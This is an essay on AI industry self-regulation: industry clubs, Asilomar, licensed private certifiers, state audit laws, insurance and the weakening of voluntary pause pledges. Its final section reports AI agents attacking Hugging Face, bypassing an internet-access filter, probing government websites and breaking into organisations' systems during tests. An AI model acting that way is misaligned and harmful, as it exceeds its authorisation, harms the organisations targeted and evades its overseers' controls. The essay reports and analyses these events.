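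Project Glasswing involved more restraint. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The danger was plausible, because Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic but also maintain software that billions of people use. OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier.

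Anthropic did not need a pact to do this, and could act at once. But defenders keep their head start only until somebody releases an equally capable model more freely. By the end of April, the UK's AISI had published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Meserole says also performed extremely well. A company that controls access also decides whom to protect first. Meserole thinks the new capabilities will hit small water, energy and healthcare operators and local governments especially hard. Laboratories are unlikely to think of these first when choosing partners.

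### What members get from a club

Political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash have a theory of why companies join voluntary schemes, which they treat as clubs. Members take on burdens that the law doesn't impose and in return get a benefit that outsiders don't, usually a good reputation. Cleaner air can't be a company's reason for joining an environmental club, because outsiders benefit from it too.

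*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits, improved compliance with government regulation. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox had found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which then had no real sanctions, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. When membership of a voluntary programme is valuable, it attracts companies that want the benefits without doing the work, so someone has to check that members comply.

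Members probably don't gain much from the Forum's badge, since few customers have heard of it and it doesn't certify that members are any safer than xAI. Shared information is more likely to be valuable. If each of the six members finds and reports ten serious flaws a year that the others have missed, each receives fifty reports in return, while an outsider receives none. Members also get help against copiers, which is worth money, and a legally vetted place to talk.

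This creates a dilemma for the planned sharing with non-members. Warning every developer about a dangerous flaw makes the public safer, but outsiders have less reason to join if they get the warnings anyway. The Forum could ask them for reports in return, which would keep the exchange fair but would not make membership more valuable.

More importantly, the benefits of membership are too small to induce much restraint. The prospect of losing fifty reports a year might persuade a company to send in its own ten, but it won't persuade a company to give up its lead in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the Forum made slowing down a condition of membership, a laboratory that didn't want to slow down could leave.

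### Asilomar as a test

Molecular biologists once agreed to stop promising research, and people often cite them as the model for AI. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Participants at a research conference wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered to advise the government. The Academy asked the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write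 guidelines.

The pause appears to have held. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists and some from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, at a meeting sponsored by the Academy. Most agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would put off a few of the most dangerous experiments.

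Scientists spotted the danger, stopped work and sorted the experiments by risk, and they did so faster than Congress could have. But public institutions were involved throughout. Government agencies helped pay for the Asilomar conference, where lawyers warned participants that they could be sued if an experiment made someone ill. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that built on the conference's recommendations, and institutions that broke them risked losing their grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many said they would comply. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none.

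Asilomar supports self-organisation as a way to start, with a respected private body as convenor. It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint can last, because the purely voluntary phase ran for only about seven months and NIH funding backed the rules that followed.

Biologists also had less reason to cheat than AI laboratories would. A biologist who ignored the pause would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach, whereas an AI laboratory can profit from a secret training run for months. Berg noted in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that most of the scientists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many by then worked for companies with commercial interests. AI laboratories also have no equivalent of NIH. The nearest thing may be their investors and chip suppliers, and Huang, who runs the most important of those suppliers,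 opposes a slowdown.

### Where laboratories want an outsider

The laboratories seem to prefer some outside authority for standards. Hassabis's July proposal was for a body with US government backing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the three had wanted federal oversight. When a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, they decided to go ahead without it and aimed to launch by early 2027.

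This is good evidence that companies can keep going when government stalls, but also that they regarded acting without it as second best. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that failed to meet them. It might still offer a more valuable club benefit than the Forum does, if insurers, large customers or courts came to treat its approval as a sign of reasonable care. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached two former White House officials about running it, which suggests that they also want someone whom people outside the industry will trust.

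An outsider with no power to punish companies can still bring rivals together. King Charles III, a head of state who does not govern, hosted technology leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September and at Buckingham Palace in December. Executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, came to the second meeting to launch a set of principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This is hard to object to, but it would also be hard to show that a company had broken it.

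Laboratories cooperate well on work that benefits each of them, such as sharing jailbreaks, detecting attempts to copy their models, comparing tests and drafting technical advice. They need an outsider when cooperating means giving up a lead. Schulman's order of work could still make sense, because the laboratories understand training well enough to draft a pacing mechanism now. If they take Asilomar as their model, they should write the mechanism so that somebody else can enforce it.

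## The case for private regulators licensed by the state

Under the third position, the state would license private bodies to regulate AI developers and revoke the licence of any that do the job badly. Supporters think private regulators could hire experts and adopt new tools faster than a government agency, and that a licence would give them authority that an association of laboratories lacks. They disagree about who should decide how safe a model must be, whether developers should have to take part, and what developers should get in return.

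### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2023 paper. Government would license several private regulators in each field. Each regulated company would have to choose one, but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Hadfield and Clark expected these regulators to write requirements and monitor compliance much as government agencies do, and also to invent new methods, some using AI.

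Hadfield and Freedman describe how licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would work. Government first decides which outcomes matter, such as stopping models from helping with biological weapons or copying themselves. An organisation that wants a licence then submits a plan showing that its methods are independent, credible and adequate to the risk. Several IVOs can hold licences for the same outcome. One might have biologists question a model about pathogens, while another uses AI agents to search for jailbreaks. The IVO designs and runs the tests, and the developer pays. An IVO can lose its licence if its plan proves misleading, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

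A bill in Ohio would give a developer that submitted to a licensed IVO a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume it had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman also expect insurers to charge verified developers less and large customers to insist on verification before they buy.

### Ball's offer of legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme that would offer developers a bigger reward. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which Freedman runs, and at two think tanks.

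In his plan, a legislature creates a commission of outside appointees and officials with AI expertise. The commission licenses private bodies that can show they are technically and legally credible and independent of industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers may apply for a certificate, and each year the body audits those it has certified. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its model.

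If a customer used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer, just as they can't sue a phone company over a scammer's call. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

A developer loses this protection if it breaks the private body's standards and the body withdraws its certificate. If the commission withdraws the body's licence, every developer the body certified loses protection at once. Ball intends this collective penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

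Ball leaves more to private bodies than Hadfield does. His commission would mainly judge whether applicants were technically capable and have no broad power to make rules. Lawmakers might later set targets, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents, but at first the private bodies would decide what counted as safe enough. This brings back the democratic deficit that worries Hadfield and Freedman. Ball also doesn't specify who would pay the certifiers, though he expects generous support from philanthropists and other private funders.

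Much of Ball's case consists of objections to the alternatives. He argues that a central AI regulator would give every profession that AI threatens, including law and medicine, a single place to lobby for restrictions. He also argues that Congress underfunds even agencies whose work it supports, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has bipartisan backing to enforce export controls on AI chips but uses outdated computers. He cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, and he fears that judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first real safety rules. These complaints are fair, but they don't show that private certifiers would do better. Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able people.

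The legal protection can also leave victims without compensation. If the swindler in the example has spent the money, nobody is left to compensate them. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or replace it with a rebuttable presumption. He thinks some developers might then decline to join.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, points out in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that developers will accept oversight in exchange for protection only if they fear liability, and that they fear it largely because it is unpredictable. A state that made its liability law clearer and fairer would therefore make certification less attractive. Leicht also doubts that lawsuits frighten people who believe their next model will transform history.

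### An industry regulator with compulsory membership

Thomas thinks both plans go halfway towards the self-regulatory organisation, a model that already exists in finance. In his version, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join one industry body. The thresholds might depend on computing power, revenue or research spending. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that body, and xAI would have to join.

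Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Staff on loan from the laboratories would help write the audit rules, and members' fees would pay salaries that government can't match. Major rules would need public comment and the agency's approval. Minor ones, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them afterwards.

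If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release. A developer that released the model without submitting them could face a fine or a suspension of the model, and in extreme cases the body could bar the developer from operating. If the body failed to act, the agency could go to court itself. Ball's certifiers would have no such power to stop a release.

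| | Regulatory markets | Ball's certification | Industry regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Government | Mostly the private bodies | The industry body, with agency approval |
| Who tests or audits? | Competing private verifiers | Competing private bodies | The industry body or outside auditors |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, in the 2023 version | No | Yes, above set thresholds |
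| Who pays? | The developer being tested | Not specified | All members, through fees |
| What do developers gain? | A stronger defence in court, and perhaps cheaper insurance and more customers | Protection from tort claims over misuse | Equal rules for their rivals |
| What is the main penalty? | Loss of verification | Loss of legal protection | Fines, suspension or a ban |

The most important difference is that membership of Thomas's body would be compulsory. A reckless developer could ignore Ball's certifiers and risk being sued, but it would have to belong to Thomas's body to stay in business. The drawback is that the regulated companies would help to run their regulator. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, each with a lot of political influence, and says the agency would have to be willing to intervene.

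### What has become law

California's Senate Bill 813 started close to Ball's plan. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025) summarises an early version in which the state attorney general would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms. That version would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met a regulator's standards. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would publish minimum standards and "advanced safety standards". Fathom sponsored this version and technology trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026).

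The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the commission nor the liability shield. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues a developer that has been audited to a recognised standard, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Act sets requirements for verifiers but doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach.

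The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a voluntary framework and the first such law in the nation in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Connecticut has a good claim to have been first. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law and AI, the state enacted a pilot in the spring that allows it to approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. The essay describes SB 813 as having failed, but only the bill's liability shield did.

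Assembly Bill 1405, which became law on the same day as SB 813, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. Auditors must avoid financial and business ties that could impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the attorney general. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

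Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires them for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no equivalent requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer is meeting its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a safety framework that satisfied the Act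 but was too weak.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developer covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. For the largest laboratories it is trivial, and the bad publicity from a failed audit may worry them more.

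California will therefore approve verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them, while Illinois will require audits a year before California's register becomes compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers, combining the two states' ideas.

### Choosing and paying the certifier

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these schemes, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A certifier known for rejecting models would lose customers, so certifiers might compete to be lenient.

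Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a certifier expects $25 million in profit over the next five years from a developer whose latest model is borderline. If the certifier fails the model, the developer will go elsewhere. If it passes the model, the government may find out and withdraw its licence, which is worth $100 million in future profit. Passing the model is more profitable on average unless the chance of losing the licence is above 25%.

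California's SB 813 only partly deals with this. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates but may not make the payment depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a good report. The verifier could still lose the $25 million, because the developer can hire somebody else next year. Illinois's ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise no developer could hire an auditor.

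Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private regulation can fail. Before 2008, companies that issued bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to another. Financial regulators had also written ratings into their rules, which gave the agencies some public authority. The agencies gave high ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and Leicht points out that serious scrutiny came only after the crash. The fees were one cause of the high ratings, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how many mortgages could fail together. A 2006 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) register and examine rating agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. The comparison is uncomfortable for Ball because his commission would have similarly limited powers.

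AI certifiers might be even harder to judge than rating agencies. Borrowers default fairly often, so people can eventually compare ratings with results. A certifier that wrongly passes a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster will probably look competent for years.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a more encouraging case. Stockbroking firms fund it but can't switch to a more lenient regulator, so FINRA can fine a broker or ban it for life without driving the others away. Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion. The SEC must approve FINRA's major rules and requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry. Brokers can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

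Self-regulation in finance has still failed at times. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public. The industry's regulators and the SEC also missed Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud for years, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards. Neither failure came from competition for clients. The evidence from finance suggests that letting companies choose their regulator is more dangerous than letting them fund it, though two cases are too few to be sure.

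### What it would take to keep certifiers honest

One way to remove developers' choice of certifier is for a public body to keep a list of licensed certifiers and assign one to each developer at random. Another is to have all developers pay into a common fund, which then pays certifiers a fixed rate.

Economists including Esther Duflo tested both ideas together in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. This is good evidence that auditors' incentives matter, but it is much easier to measure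 smoke from a chimney than whether a model would help a terrorist.

Random assignment needs enough certifiers to choose from. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly and two have recently worked for the developer, only one is left and the assignment cannot be random. Government would also have to track those conflicts of interest. Developers could no longer choose their certifier, which would weaken the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball count on to produce better methods. Certifiers could still compete to win licences, but then officials would have to judge whose methods were best.

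A common fund needs somebody with the power to set a fee and collect it from every developer. This is straightforward if membership is compulsory, as it is for brokers. In an opt-in scheme, a developer that disliked the fee or was assigned a strict certifier could leave, and would stay only if the legal protection outweighed those drawbacks. A plan to assign certifiers could also fail politically. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the system.

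The threat of losing a licence works better combined with the other two. In the example above, a certifier that gained nothing from pleasing the developer would have no reason to risk even a 1% chance of losing its $100 million licence. But there has to be some chance of losing it, so government needs people who can recheck a certifier's work. Thomas objects that under regulatory markets, officials would have to develop and run their own tests, duplicating what the certifiers do. Rechecking a sample might be enough, as in Gujarat, but even that would require staff who understand frontier models and have access to them.

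Ball's collective penalty is meant to make developers watch one another. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance each year of a failure serious enough for its certifier to lose its licence. A developer that is the certifier's only client has a 2% chance of losing its protection. With ten clients and independent failures, the chance is 18%. So a developer has good reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients, but also to prefer a certifier with few clients of any kind. Thomas argues that certifiers with few members would have little peer pressure, and suggests that a minimum membership would be needed to fix this. If a certifier covered most of the industry, however, officials might hesitate to strip every major laboratory of protection because of one laboratory's failure.

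Supervising private regulators is not cheap for the state. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that just registering auditors and handling complaints under an early version of AB 1405 would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405* (2025). The SEC, which oversees FINRA, has a slightly larger budget than FINRA itself. Leicht worries that private governance would encourage governments to let their expertise decline when they need more of it to supervise the private regulators.

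### Insurance as another private check

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. A certifier might lose its licence for passing a dangerous model, but an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. The insurer therefore has its own reasons to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

Insurers do this well when losses are frequent, fairly small and unlikely to happen all at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year, an insurer can expect about ten claims and charge each company $10,000 plus costs. It can also see which precautions reduce claims. Thomas writes that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, and eventually succeeded mostly by requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates and a second step at login. He concludes that insurance can discourage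 the worst practices but is less useful for finding the best ones.

Insurance premiums are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion would go bankrupt after paying that much, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. Even if it knew the odds exactly, its premium might reflect only 1% of the expected damage. To avoid bankruptcy, it also has good reason to cap its payouts or exclude catastrophes from the policy. The victims or the government usually bear the remaining losses.

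Thomas reports that all the private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. The US government provides further cover above that and regulates the plants directly. Insurers can also withdraw when they can't predict how courts will rule. In the 1980s, as Ball recounts, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even some towns struggling to buy insurance.

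Insurance also fits badly with Ball's plan. Insurers care about a developer's safety because the developer might have to pay damages. If a certificate protects the developer from claims over misuse, the insurer no longer has a financial reason to worry about misuse. Lawmakers who want insurers to act as a check on developers would have to leave much of the liability in place.

### What government would still have to do

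Under licensing, private regulators would design the tests and do most routine inspection. Ball would also leave them most decisions about how safe a model should be, and Thomas would let the industry draft the rules. Government would still grant and withdraw licences, decide who is liable for harm, and deal with developers that refused to cooperate. Under Ball's plan, it would also need some other way to stop a dangerous release. These tasks take fewer staff than testing every model directly, but they require much the same expertise.

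Government would also still do much of the convening. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to bring together working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But Ball thinks a neutral private body would be better than a regulator at hosting exchanges of sensitive information.

Neither kind of host would settle how fast the laboratories should develop AI. A certifier can check whether each model meets a safety standard, but five laboratories could all pass and still be racing each other. To slow them down, someone with authority over all five would have to make the pace of development part of the standard.

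## Do voluntary commitments hold under competition?

Nobody has that authority over the laboratories yet, so their restraint depends largely on their own promises. The laboratories have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them. The laboratories have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice or helped their business, but several have rewritten promises that might have made them lose their lead.

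### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would test their models ("red-teaming") for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and label audio and images made by AI. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. None of the eight commitments was to slow down or hold back a model.

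Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, agreed about 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

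| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues report two different averages for model weight security. The difference is consistent with their two scores for Palantir, which are 0% in one place and 100% in another. Weight security is the weakest commitment by either average, and at least ten companies scored zero on it.

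A company that scored zero on security may still have good security. Companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to potential thieves, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. High scores can also mislead. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, while the eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

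The individual items are more informative about competition than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, since this is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Membership may have helped, but the White House also mostly had the members' products in mind.

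The study has no baseline, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 would get the same score as one that started because it had promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet a commitment six months after making it, partly to make the commitment's effect clearer.

### What the Seoul signatories published

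Sixteen companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, or 60% of the signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

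The latest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed at Seoul but still had none. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed. The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because they take guidance from draft laws and official standards.

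The leading laboratories have therefore kept this promise, which had a deadline and was easy for the public to check. But a company can publish a framework without promising much in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These low scores are hard to blame entirely on immature science, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

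Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often don't say who would decide. Some frameworks had become weaker from one version to the next, without clear justification.

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. It also found that all of these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and chose the panel, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check whether the pledges changed by reading the companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues had also seen some commitments weaken the year before.

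California's SB 53 now gives these promises some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. But a developer can avoid a fine by removing a commitment from its framework before acting against it.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, the best-known promise in the field, on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) (Anthropic, 2026). The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. This system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to the text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety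 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Version 3.0 relies mostly on disclosure. Anthropic publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and reports on its models' risks, and outsiders review some of the reports. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what remains of the pause pledge as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

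Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had two main reasons for the change. One is the collective action problem. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace. The other is that the old policy created perverse incentives, because a company that has to stop when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it.

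Anthropic also judged its old policy a mixed success, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and given lawmakers in California and New York an idea for legislation. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had changed some of the requirements when they became inconvenient.

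The collective action argument is serious, but it was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The company seems to have hoped that others would follow. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still writes that risk governance should be "exportable". Its rivals copied the idea of a framework and then, like Anthropic, backed away from the commitment to stop.

People disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy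 did bind the company, and that he should hold it to account. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the exception was in the text but people outside the company relied on what its staff told them.

The new wording matters most when rivals are close. A laboratory with a one-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead, while one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Anthropic has therefore kept the possibility of a pause for when it is well ahead and has the least to lose, but given it up for when rivals are close, which is the situation that worries people who fear a race.

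Promises that depend on competitors' behaviour also tend to fail together. Suppose five laboratories each promise to keep a safeguard unless a rival releases an equally capable model without it. If a sixth company that promised nothing released such a model, all five would be free to drop the safeguard. But the condition can also deter the five from dropping it, because each has a reason to keep the safeguard if it knows the others would follow its lead in abandoning it. It does not deter a company that never wanted the safeguard, though.

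Anthropic has kept revising the policy. METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 by November 2026, the fifth version in nine months. Many of the changes may be small, but an outsider who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy must first find out which version applied at the time.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition makes unilateral restraint impossible, no laboratory should have stopped anything in the months that followed. Two of them did.

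OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September.

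A second pause followed later that month. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Within days OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

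Anthropic's pause was smaller. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

Neither company has said how much it lost by pausing, but the dates suggest that the August pauses set training back by weeks at most. OpenAI released Astra six days after resuming its largest run, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it announced its pause. Both companies went on selling their products. OpenAI gave up more in September, when it began a second pause, with no end date, within days of Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. However, customers don't seem to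 have left. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, well above the just over $40 billion reported in August.

The companies' reasons for stopping are less clear. OpenAI had lost control of its own agents, which endangered OpenAI as well as everyone else, and a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell. Zuckerberg's argument from incentives would explain much of the decision to stop without assuming any goodwill.

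The companies also had legal reasons to pause in August. Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime. According to Axios, the FTC was investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The government had shown it was willing to stop a model. In June, as the Future of Life Institute recounts, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A Senate investigation of OpenAI began in September, too late to explain the pause.

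OpenAI's own framework may also have mattered, since it requires safeguards for models at the Critical level during development as well as at release. If so, the voluntary commitment worked as intended, although California could also have fined OpenAI for ignoring it. OpenAI may also have acted partly out of conviction, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate that from its other motives.

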